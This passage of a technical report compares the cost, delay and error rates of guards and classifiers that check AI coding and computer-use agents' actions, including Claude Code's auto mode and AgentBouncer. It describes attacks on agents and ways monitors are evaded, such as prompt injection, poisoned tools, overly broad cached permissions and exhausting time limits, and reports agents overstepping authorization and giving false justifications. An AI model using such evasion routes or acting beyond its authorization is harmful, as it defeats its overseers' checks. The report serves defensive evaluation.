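Dividing the cost by completed tasks doesn't reveal the problem. If the totals cover all 560 cases, the filter uses about 26,000 weighted tokens per completed task and the unguarded agent 78,000, because abandoned runs use so few tokens. The comparison also needs a cost for each failed task, such as the cost of having a person do it. At DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash, 15 cents per million weighted tokens, the filter saves about $2.21 over the whole test. Even at ten cents per failed task, its 168 additional failures would cost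 $16.80.

The filter did much better on AgentDojo's shorter tasks. With an agent on GPT-4o-mini, it raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 37% to 49%. Shorter tasks probably suit the filter better because the necessary tools are easier to name in advance when there are only a few steps. An operator therefore can't apply a utility figure from one set of tasks to another.

The agents guarded by the two classifiers completed almost no tasks, yet used 46% and 83% more weighted tokens than the unguarded agent. The classifiers remove suspicious passages from tool results, sometimes along with information the task requires, and the agents presumably kept looking for it.

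ActGuard used 26% more weighted tokens than an agent with no defence and took twice as long, adding 52 seconds per task. Most of that delay comes from a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which calculates how strongly each passage pushed the agent toward an unexpected tool. Token counts can understate the price of this step. If the local model occupied a GPU for all 52 seconds, the rent would be almost 6 cents per task at $4 an hour, while the additional tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent. Several agents can share the GPU, but the total should still include its rent. DRIFT used nearly the same number of tokens as ActGuard but took more than twice as long, so token counts are also a poor guide to waiting time.

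It is also not certain which agent produced these costs. The caption names DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the utility and attack figures match the paper's results for GPT-4o-mini. The difference matters because ActGuard lowered task completion under attack on one model and raised it on the other. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, ActGuard cut the attack success rate from 5.36% to zero, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67.68% to 57.50%. On GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, that share rose because attacks had derailed so many of the unguarded runs.

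### Tokens per completed task

Cost per completed task is more useful when the agent can still do most of its work with the defence in place. SafePred is a guard for agents that operate a desktop computer. It predicts the immediate and later consequences of each proposed action and, if it expects a violation of the safety policy, advises the agent on how to try again. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests the guard on the OS-Harm benchmark with a GPT-4o agent. The last column of the table divides the average tokens by the share of completed tasks.

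| Guard | Tokens per task | Latency (presumably seconds per task) | Tasks completed | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133,000 | 78.5 | 22% | 605,000 |
| General safety prompt | 116,000 | 81.6 | 16% | 727,000 |
| HarmonyGuard | 159,000 | 234.8 | 24% | 662,000 |
| SafePred on Qwen3-Max | 248,000 | 232.6 | 35% | 709,000 |
| SafePred on a fine-tuned 8B model | 224,000 | 212.5 | 23% | 972,000 |

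Adding a general safety prompt to the agent cuts token use by 13% per task but raises it by 20% per completed task, because the agent completes fewer tasks. SafePred on Qwen3-Max, a large proprietary model, uses 86% more tokens per task but only 17% more per completed task, because its advice helps the agent complete more of them. It also triples the wait, which may rule it out when a user is watching the screen.

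The smaller backbone reduced the wait by only 9%, and the agent completed far fewer tasks. Chen and colleagues had trained that model on examples from OS-Harm itself, so it may do worse elsewhere. These totals can't be converted directly into dollars because they combine tokens from the agent's model and the guard's, which have different prices.

### Retries and other extra work for the agent

Some guards add most of their overhead through extra calls to the agent's own model. Tool-Guard protects against poisoned tool descriptions, where an attacker hides an instruction in one tool's description to make the agent misuse another tool. It divides the tools into two lists and prompts the agent's model separately for a next action from each list. It then checks the chosen action against the user's request and the earlier results. If the action fails, Tool-Guard moves that tool to the other list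 and requests a new plan.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tool-Guard uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The agent's own model does the extra planning, at its usual price, so the bill can be roughly 50% higher. Tool-Guard's two planning requests don't depend on each other, so the system can send them at the same time and avoid doubling the wait. SafeMCP also makes one additional call per step, but to a model that costs a small fraction of what the agent's does.

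A false block has a similar effect with any guard. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with 40 checks per run, uses GPT-6 Astra. After each block, the model has to reread its history, which averages about 19,400 tokens, and propose another action. This costs about 2 cents for cached input and another cent for 200 output tokens. A false-positive rate of 10% would mean four such blocks, which would add about 12 cents to the run, compared with 15 cents for the guard itself. The guard also has to check the new proposals, and the messages about the blocks stay in the history for the rest of the run.

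When the guard blocks an action, the log should record whether the agent repeated it, found another way or gave up. Repeating the same action is wasted work, and a clearer explanation from the guard may prevent it. A limit on retries controls the cost of a single action. ActGuard, for example, allows two repairs per action.

Attackers can exploit retries too. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues planted the same hostile instruction many times in the data of ActGuard's agent. The attacks did not succeed more often, but on some tasks the additional checks and new proposals used up the allowed attempts, and the agent failed to finish. An attacker who can't get past a guard may still make it more expensive to run, so a test should record the cost of attacked runs separately.

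### Which measurements can be compared

| Guard | Test and agent's model | Unit | Without guard | With guard | Tasks completed, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 277 steps, GPT-5.5; guard on one A40 | Seconds per step | 3.75 | 5.32 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | Same steps, agent and GPU | Seconds per step | 3.75 | 3.90 | – |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn under attack; GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek V4 Flash | Millions of weighted tokens, whole test | 15.50 | 19.48 | 35% and 48% |
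| Tool filter | Same as ActGuard | Millions of weighted tokens, whole test | 15.50 | 0.78 | 35% and 5% |
| SafeMCP | ToolEmu, agent at GPT-4o's price | Dollars, whole test, modelled from input only | 2.42 | 1.50 | 25% and 22% |
| AgentMonitor | Same as SafeMCP | Dollars, whole test, modelled from input only | 2.42 | 3.87 | 25% and 22% |
| SafePred | OS-Harm, GPT-4o; guard on Qwen3-Max | Tokens per task, both models | 133,000 | 248,000 | 22% and 35% |
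| HarmonyGuard | Same as SafePred | Tokens per task, both models | 133,000 | 159,000 | 22% and 24% |
| Tool-Guard | AgentDojo and a second benchmark, ASB | Tokens relative to no defence | 1 | About 1.5 | – |

The first two rows can be compared with each other, as can ActGuard with the tool filter, SafeMCP with AgentMonitor, and SafePred with HarmonyGuard, because each pair uses the same tasks, agent and unit. Tool-Guard can't be compared directly with any other row. The token increases for ActGuard (26%), SafePred (86%) and Tool-Guard (50%) should not be ranked, because the three tests differ in task length, in the share of attacks and in how they count tokens.

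## Deciding which actions need a model's judgement

Most of an agent's actions are harmless and repetitive, so when a guard sends every action to a model, the money goes mainly to approvals. An operator can settle many actions with a fixed list or by reusing an earlier verdict, and call the guard's model only for the rest. This reduces cost and delay, but no model will catch a mistake in the list.

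### Lists, boundaries and remembered decisions

An allow list contains the actions that may run without a check, and a deny list contains those that may never run. An entry usually combines an operation with a resource, such as reading any file in the project folder. Anthropic uses an allow list to exempt file reads and searches in Claude Code. If an action matches both lists, the deny entry should take precedence, so that an operator can allow access to a folder and still block access to one file in it.

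A sandbox, a closed environment that limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, needs fewer entries. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary need approval, which a second model can give, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

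At that rate, the earlier example with 40 actions would need about three checks. The guard's bill would fall from 15 cents to about 4 cents with caching, and the wait would fall from 98 seconds to less than 15 seconds.

The guard can also store a verdict and reuse it when the agent repeats an action, such as opening the same log file twenty times. The operator must decide how long a verdict stays valid. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. The guard stores a verdict for the next occurrence, for the current task or for all tasks. It deletes the first two kinds when the task changes, because an action that one task requires may be sabotage in another.

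Finally, the guard can extend a verdict to related resources. A test run may write hundreds of temporary files to one folder, and one permission for the whole folder avoids hundreds of calls to the model. That permission also covers files the model has never judged, so it needs more care than a verdict on a single file.

### AgentBouncer's order of lookup

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines lists, remembered verdicts and extended permissions in a guard for coding agents. The guard checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. These show what a command does when it runs. In one of the paper's attacks, a tool described as a patch checker also deletes a system file in the background. The agent's call to the tool looks harmless, but the deletion needs a system call, which AgentBouncer can refuse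 before it takes effect. For web traffic, a proxy decrypts each request so that the guard can inspect the full address and content.

Even a command that lists a folder makes many system calls. For each one, AgentBouncer goes through four steps and stops at the first match:

1. The exact cache holds the model's earlier verdicts, both allow and deny, on identical requests in the same run.
2. The preset profile holds 60 allow entries, for example for running system programs and reading shared libraries. Operators can add deny entries, but Joos and Pradel used none, to avoid fitting the profile to their test attacks.
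3. The extended cache holds permissions that the model has widened to a whole folder or to all web addresses with the same beginning.
4. The model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request however necessary it seems, and the less clear the need, the more certain it must be that the request is safe.

AgentBouncer checks the extended cache after the exact cache and the profile so that a specific refusal overrides a broad permission. If the model refuses access to one file and later allows access to the whole folder, that file remains blocked. AgentBouncer discards both caches when the run ends.

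The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call, and the request itself. It does not receive earlier tool results, so the prompt doesn't grow as the run continues, and text planted in a web page can influence the verdict only through what the agent writes. Each verdict cost $0.00048 and took 3.3 seconds on average.

A refused system call fails with a permission error, but the tool can often carry on. When there was no attack, 3.42% of harmless tool calls included at least one wrongful refusal, but only 0.25% failed because of it. A typical case is a folder listing that tries to look up user names in a system file. If the guard refuses, the listing shows user numbers instead.

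### The test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel wrote 85 attack goals, such as overwriting credentials or sending a configuration file to an outside server. They delivered each goal in four ways: through an instruction in the task description, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and repository code that runs with the tests. They paired each of the 340 attacks with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with hidden tests that check the fix. The agent, AgentBouncer and AgentSentinel all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

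The attack success column covers the 340 attacks. The other columns cover 85 tasks without an attack, and the extra cost and time are relative to the agent without a guard.

| Guard | Model calls per task | Extra cost | Extra time | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
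| AgentSpec (rules only) | 0 | 12% | −2% | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| AgentSentinel | 63.7 | 364% | 356% | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 | 38% | 79% | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer's profile without a model | 0 | – | – | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

With AgentBouncer, 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded. Most of these were steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The agent solved about as many tasks with the guard as without it. The difference was roughly one task in 85, which may be chance, but a test of this size could also miss a loss of a few percentage points.

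The guard added $0.0036 per task, which comes to 38% only because the agent itself cost less than one cent.

The delay matters more, since the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. The model's verdicts took about 25 of the extra 48 seconds. Much of the rest presumably went to intercepting and looking up about 28,000 system calls, at just under a millisecond each. If so, a faster model could remove only about half the delay.

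AgentSentinel made eight times as many model calls and still let three times as many attacks succeed. According to Joos and Pradel, it judged events after they had happened and then stopped the process responsible, by which time 24 attacks had already done their full damage. Hu and colleagues instead describe a guard that suspends a sensitive operation until it has been judged. An operator can test whether any guard blocks actions before they happen by having the agent delete a worthless file that the guard is set to protect, then checking whether the file is still there.

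More model calls also don't help if the model has no access to the attack. DRIFT held the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDyn to 3.57%, but here it made 35 calls per task and 83.53% of the attacks succeeded. It can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so it stopped none of the attacks that used malicious tools or planted code.

All these figures come from AgentBouncer's own developers, who had to adapt some of the competing guards to their agent. They have promised to release the code and data but had not done so when the paper appeared.

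### Which component settles how much

An average task without an attack required 28,167 decisions on system calls:

| Component | Share of decisions | Decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Preset profile | 96.69% | about 27,200 |
| Exact and extended caches together | 3.28% | about 920 |
| Model | 0.03% | 7.8 |

The caches settle few decisions, but they greatly reduce the cost. Without them, about 930 requests per task would go to the model, which would cost about 45 cents and take about 51 minutes at the average cost and time per verdict. Joos and Pradel calculate that with neither the profile nor the caches, each task would cost about $13 and take about 25.5 hours.

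These percentages count system calls, and a single command can make thousands of them, so an operator shouldn't expect a list to settle 97% of an agent's tool calls. Codex's figure of about 93% counts the agent's actions and is a better guide for most guards. AgentSentinel checks only events that its designers consider sensitive, so its model has to judge a larger share of them. In Hu and colleagues' test, rules settled 56% of 4,990 events, the cache 14% and the model 30%, or about 25 model calls for each of the 60 tasks.

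### What the savings can cost in safety

Two of the 36 successful attacks on AgentBouncer's agent got through because a cached permission was too broad. In one, the agent ran a harmless search that read a file about the machine's processors, deep inside the system folder /sys. The model allowed the search and extended the permission to all of /sys. Later in the run, a malicious tool read a kernel setting elsewhere in that folder, and the cached permission allowed this read without a check by the model.

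The damage was slight, because the setting gives only the size of a block of reserved memory and the model allowed the same read in other attacks when asked. But the same mistake could expose secrets in a folder that also holds harmless files. AgentBouncer's prompt tells the model to extend a permission only if everything below the folder is equally safe, so the limit depends on the model's judgement. It would be safer to also enforce a limit in code, with a list of folders, such as /sys and the user's home folder, that no extended permission may cover as a whole.

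A cached verdict can also go out of date. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then overwrites the script, the cache will allow the new version too. AgentBouncer still checks the system calls that the new script makes, so it has another chance to stop the attack. A guard that checks only tool calls doesn't get that chance, so it should store a fingerprint of the script's content with the verdict and query the model again if the content changes.

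Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use permissions from one task in the next. The attack worked when AgentSentinel ran on GPT-4-Turbo. The guard detected the new task and emptied its cache, but the model's summary of the new task still included the old one, so the model kept approving operations that only the old task had justified. A guard should therefore build its description of a new task from the user's new request, without the old summary.

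AgentSentinel saves time in two other ways that leave some actions unchecked. It checks the agent's process and the programs started from it only down to the fourth level, and two attacks went undetected because they acted at the fifth. It also stops checking a process once the checks on it reach a total time limit, which was 110 seconds in the experiments. An attacker might be able to use up that time with harmless but suspicious-looking operations before starting the real attack.

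### How far rules go without a model

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that a program can check. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require asking the user (the response) before a bank transfer (the trigger) if the recipient is not a family member (the condition). Checking a rule's conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for a coding agent whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds. The paper reports that its rules caught more than 90% of unsafe code before it ran.

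In Joos and Pradel's test, AgentSpec caused no measurable delay and needed no model calls, but the agent cost 12% more to run, presumably because it had to work around refusals. AgentSpec's rules stopped every planted script and all but 5.88% of the prompt injections. However, 89.41% of the attacks through malicious tools succeeded, because a call to such a tool contains no suspicious text.

The rules also made 25.87% of harmless tool calls fail, largely because one rule blocks every command that runs Python. Coding agents use Python all the time, and without it the agent submitted mostly untested code. But the same rule blocked all the planted scripts and most of the attacks hidden in repositories, so narrowing it would make the agent more useful but let more attacks through.

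The comparison puts AgentSpec at a disadvantage because many of its rules require a person's approval, and Joos and Pradel replaced that step with an automatic refusal. In the original test, people looked at 24 flagged programs that unpacked stored data and approved all of them. The comparison also favors AgentSpec in one way, because its rules were written for the same collection of risky code from which Joos and Pradel took their attack goals. Unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often.

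A strict allow list has the opposite problem, because it also blocks legitimate work. When Joos and Pradel removed the model from AgentBouncer and refused everything outside the preset profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks because it could not save changes to files. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem for Progent, a guard with a fixed policy for each agent, which blocked 97.7% of attacks and reduced utility to 69.2%.

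Agent-Sentry's own guard builds its allow list from recorded runs. When the list was built from four fifths of the runs and tested on the remaining fifth, utility was 89–97% and the guard blocked 95–97% of attacks. Building the list from all the runs raised utility to 99.8% but reduced the share of attacks blocked to 94.4%. The 99.8% figure is too optimistic because the list was tested on the same runs it was built from, but recorded runs are a good place to start.

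### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

To build a list, the operator can record a few hundred ordinary runs and group the actions by tool and resource. The operator can then sort the groups by how hard the actions are to undo, if they can be undone at all, and by whether they affect only the current task's files, other parts of the company's systems, or the outside world. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code uses similar criteria to define the model's job, which is to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

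| | Within the task's own files | Elsewhere in the company's systems | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Allow | Allow listed places, deny secrets, send the rest to the model | Allow listed sites, send the rest to the model |
| Change that is easy to undo | Allow | Model, with the verdict valid for this task | Model, every time |
| Change that is hard to undo | Model | Model, and a person if the stakes are high | A person, or deny |

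In the bill-paying example, the three tool calls before the transfer only read from places that the operator can list, so they don't need a check. The transfer sends money out of the company and is hard to undo, so it needs a person's approval, or at least the model's if the company decides that small payments don't justify interrupting someone. This reduces the number of checks on actions from four to one. Opening the bill is itself harmless, even if the bill contains a planted instruction, as long as the check on the transfer catches the result.

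Some actions can't be classified by the command alone because it doesn't determine what will happen. Running Python can do anything from adding two numbers to erasing a disk, so an allow list shouldn't include it unless a sandbox or a check on system calls limits the effects. If a command chains several others together, the whole command should go to the model unless each part is on the allow list.

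Handwritten lists often break this rule. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is much the same in practice. Auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands bypass the model.

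A rule that allows an interpreter is therefore the clearest sign that a list is too loose. Other signs appear only in tests. If an attack succeeds and the log shows that the harmful action never reached the model, the entry that allowed it is too broad. The operator can also send a random sample of automatically allowed actions to the model after the run, at the lower batch price, and review any that the model refuses.

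A list is too restrictive if harmless tool calls keep failing, if the agent keeps repeating a blocked step, or if the model approves the same kind of request hundreds of times for the same reason. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because the few requests that Codex's reviewer refuses may include the actions that justify having a reviewer. The operator should add an entry for a recurring kind of request if its effects are easy to undo and limited to the task's files.

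Users may also react to a tight list by switching off the checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Operators who see this among their own users can start by looking at which questions people answer most often.

Before changing the list, the operator can replay old logs against the new version, as Joos and Pradel did to measure what each cache saved. The replay shows how many actions would go to the model and which recorded attacks would now bypass it, without making any model calls.

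## Using a cheap first check and a slower second one

Actions that no list settles go to the guard's model, which doesn't have to reason at length about each one. In a two-stage guard, a quick check screens all of these actions and passes only the suspicious ones to a careful check, which makes the final decision. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic has published its error rates with and without the careful check. OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox in place of the quick check.

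### Costs and errors of the combination

Suppose the quick check costs c₁ per action, the careful check costs c₂, and the quick check flags a share q of all actions. The expected cost per action is

c = c₁ + q·c₂.

If the quick check costs a tenth as much as the careful one and flags 10% of actions for it, using the two together costs a fifth as much as running the careful check on every action. The average cost per action is c₁ + qc₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the quick and careful checks and q is the fraction of actions flagged. The combination saves money as long as q is below 1 − c₁/c₂. The same formula gives the expected wait if c₁ and c₂ are the times the checks take.

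The guard blocks an action only if both checks object. Let f₁ be the quick check's false-positive rate and r₁ its recall. Let f₂ be the share of its false alarms that the careful check upholds, and r₂ the share of its correct flags that the careful check upholds. For the combination,

f = f₁·f₂ and r = r₁·r₂.

Using both checks blocks fewer harmless actions than using the quick check alone, but it also catches fewer dangerous ones. The careful check never receives a dangerous action that the quick check allowed, so the quick check should flag too much rather than too little.

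An operator has to measure f₂ and r₂ on actions that the quick check has flagged. Those actions look more suspicious than average, so the careful check will probably flag a larger share of the harmless ones than it would in ordinary traffic. Testing each check separately on all actions and multiplying the results would therefore give the wrong answer.

### The error rates in Claude Code

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, both checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary model. The quick check writes a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The careful check gets the same prompt with a different final instruction, which is to reason before deciding.

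| Test set | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized, though the agent is trying to help. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

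Based on the table, the quick check flags 850 out of 10,000 harmless calls and the careful check upholds 40 of those flags, so the careful check clears about 95% of the false alarms. It also clears some correct flags. On the overeager actions, recall falls from 93.4% to 83%, so the careful check clears about 11% of the correct flags, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 actions. On the synthetic leaks, it clears about 4% of the correct flags.

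The careful check let through most of the missed overeager actions, accounting for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in the miss rate. Even a perfect quick check would therefore leave more than half of the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

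Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the quick check alone would catch about nine of them and block 849 harmless actions. Both checks together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless ones. Adding the careful check therefore prevents nearly 800 wrongful blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through.

At the 3 cents per wrongful block estimated earlier for an agent on GPT-6 Astra, those blocks would cost about $23 in tokens. A single deleted database can cost far more, so the token savings don't justify the trade. A stronger reason for the second check is that the agent would be very hard to use with the quick check alone. If errors are independent, a run with 40 checks would have a 97% chance of at least one wrongful block, compared with 15% when both checks are used. Claude Code also stops and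 asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With the quick check alone, which has a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach twenty wrongful blocks after about 235 checks. With both checks, the rate is 0.4% and it would take about 5,000.

For the few actions where a miss would be very expensive, such as large payments, an operator could send flags from the quick check straight to a person. If the false-alarm rate for payments were similar, that person would have to review about one harmless payment in twelve.

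### When two checks are cheaper than one

A two-stage check on a single model saves output tokens, because the model reasons only about flagged actions. It doesn't save input tokens, since the quick check still processes everything and the careful check processes it again. In Claude Code, the careful check takes almost all of its input from the cache, because only the last instruction differs between the two checks.

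The next table applies this to the earlier example of a run with 40 actions, at $1 per million tokens for fresh input, 10 cents for cached input and $5 for output. It assumes the quick check flags 8.5% of actions. Costs are in cents per run.

| What the guard reads and writes | Careful check on every action | Quick check first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory, no caching, 200 tokens of reasoning | 81.6 | 84.6 |
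| Whole trajectory, caching, 200 tokens of reasoning | 14.9 | 11.9 |
| Whole trajectory, caching, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 30.9 | 13.3 |
| No tool results, caching, 200 tokens of reasoning | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Without caching, the quick check makes the guard slightly more expensive. It saves about 3.7 cents of reasoning per run, but rereading the flagged trajectories at full price costs 6.6 cents. With caching, the quick check saves between a fifth and more than half, depending on how much of the bill is output. The last row assumes that tool calls make up 150 of the 800 tokens added at each step and that the guard doesn't read the rest. Leaving out the tool results saves more than adding the quick check.

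The effect on waiting time is larger. At the speeds assumed earlier, the quick check cuts the delay over the run from about 98 seconds to about 27.

The quick check may flag more than 8.5% of the actions it receives. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that never reach the classifier. Including them would lower the reported share.

The quick check can also run on a cheaper model, but two models can't share a cache, so the careful model has to read each flagged trajectory at full price. If GPT-6 Luna does the quick check and the example's $1 model does the careful one, the quick checks cost 1.1 cents per run and each careful check costs about 2 cents. If Luna also flags 8.5% of actions, the total is 8 cents per run, compared with 11.9 cents for one model doing both. But if Luna flags more than about 17%, giving every action a careful check on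 the larger model would be cheaper. An operator should measure how often a cheap model flags ordinary work before using it for the quick check.

The first check can be a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that call a language model only when a probe raises an alarm. A probe adds very little cost if the model it reads is processing the text anyway, so the cost per action is close to q·c₂. Both systems look for people who misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack, and neither result shows how well a probe would judge an agent's tool calls. In Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. Operators who want to build their own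 probe generally need an open-weight model, because providers of proprietary models don't normally expose the activations.

### Which actions skip the classifier

Claude Code's classifier does not check file reads, searches or most edits to files inside the project folder. The user can review these edits in version control and undo them. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations elsewhere on the machine and the start of any subagent (a helper agent that takes over part of the task).

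According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, changes to certain protected files inside the project still go to the classifier, even if the user has written a rule that allows them. An ordinary edit skips the check but can become dangerous later, for example if the agent writes a script and then runs it. The edit stays in the record that the classifier receives, and the classifier's instructions tell it to judge the script's content when the agent tries to run it.

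In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier checks a piece of code once, before it runs, and doesn't check the individual tool calls the code makes. This reduces the number of checks, but the classifier has to predict what the code will do from its text alone.

### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

The original classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the tool results or the agent's explanations. The current version also receives the project's standing instructions to Claude but no longer receives read-only calls.

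Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because an agent can give a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had already approved the action. It removed the tool results to keep instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the page, because the user never asked for the transfer. AgentBouncer's model doesn't receive tool results either.

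Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the explanations and tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since used ordinary program code to supply some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public. These facts take few tokens and give an attacker less room to plant instructions than a full tool result would.

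A separate probe scans tool results before the agent's model reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. It doesn't block anything, so the classifier still has to stop any harmful action that follows.

If a user sets a restriction, such as telling the agent not to push, the classifier enforces it only while that message stays in the record. Long sessions get shortened, which may remove the message, so a fixed deny rule is safer for anything that must never happen.

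### Tests of auto mode in August 2026

Anthropic published four sets of results when it made auto mode the default on several plans:

| Test | Who ran it | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | A research vendor | Anthropic | Auto mode blocked 89%, the testers 13.6% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding runs | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Not stated | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |
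| 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode |
| Real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system | Anthropic | Anthropic | Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones |

In the first test, the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

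The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. People may be more careful with their own files, although Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The result supports using auto mode to replace approving prompts out of habit, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

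Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks that auto mode would miss. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against a first set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic never had access to. On the second set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set was 12% at the start, it would have ended at about 8%. The published 7% miss rate combines both sets, so it is probably slightly lower than the rate on unfamiliar attacks alone.

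Auto mode's perfect score on the prompt-injection test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent's model resisted almost all the attacks on its own. Without any permission checks, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, which left the guard very little to catch. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's Auto-review. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, though an OpenAI competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

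The comparison of real sessions isn't an experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate in August. It reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and took this as a sign that the guard was useful. But wrongful blocks alone could produce that figure, since at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checks each would include at least one wrongful block.

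Outsiders can test auto mode only inside Claude Code, because Anthropic doesn't offer it separately or publish its source code. *Ajar* (2026) measured auto mode's verdicts by instructing the agent to propose particular tool calls. When those instructions were in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated them as the user's permission. The verdicts reflected the call itself only when the instructions were in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the agent. A company that tests auto mode by typing "delete this folder" will therefore learn little about how it handles a deletion that nobody requested.

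The two-stage design also works with other models. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran Claude Code's own software with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

### Who pays for Claude Code's checks

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. The classifier's tokens counted toward the customer's usage. In August 2026, Anthropic waived the charge for these tokens on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud platform still paid, though Anthropic planned to extend the waiver to them within about a month.

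*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page of personal notes on the product, records that change for version 2.1.278, dated 19 September. According to the notes, Anthropic's servers now run the classifier by default, at no extra charge on any plan.

Anthropic's documentation confirms this only in part. If the server checks actions as part of the agent's normal model requests, there are no separate classifier calls to bill. Otherwise, Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, and Enterprise, API and cloud customers pay for those tokens. This can happen when a company's own gateway removes the request for a check or when a cloud region doesn't support server-side checks yet. The /status command shows whether server-side checking is on, so an operator can check it before budgeting zero for classifier calls.

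Claude Code now sends its own requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and since version 2.1.302 customers can choose a different model. The error rates published in March are for Sonnet 4.6, so they may no longer describe the guard that customers get.

### How Codex Auto-review works

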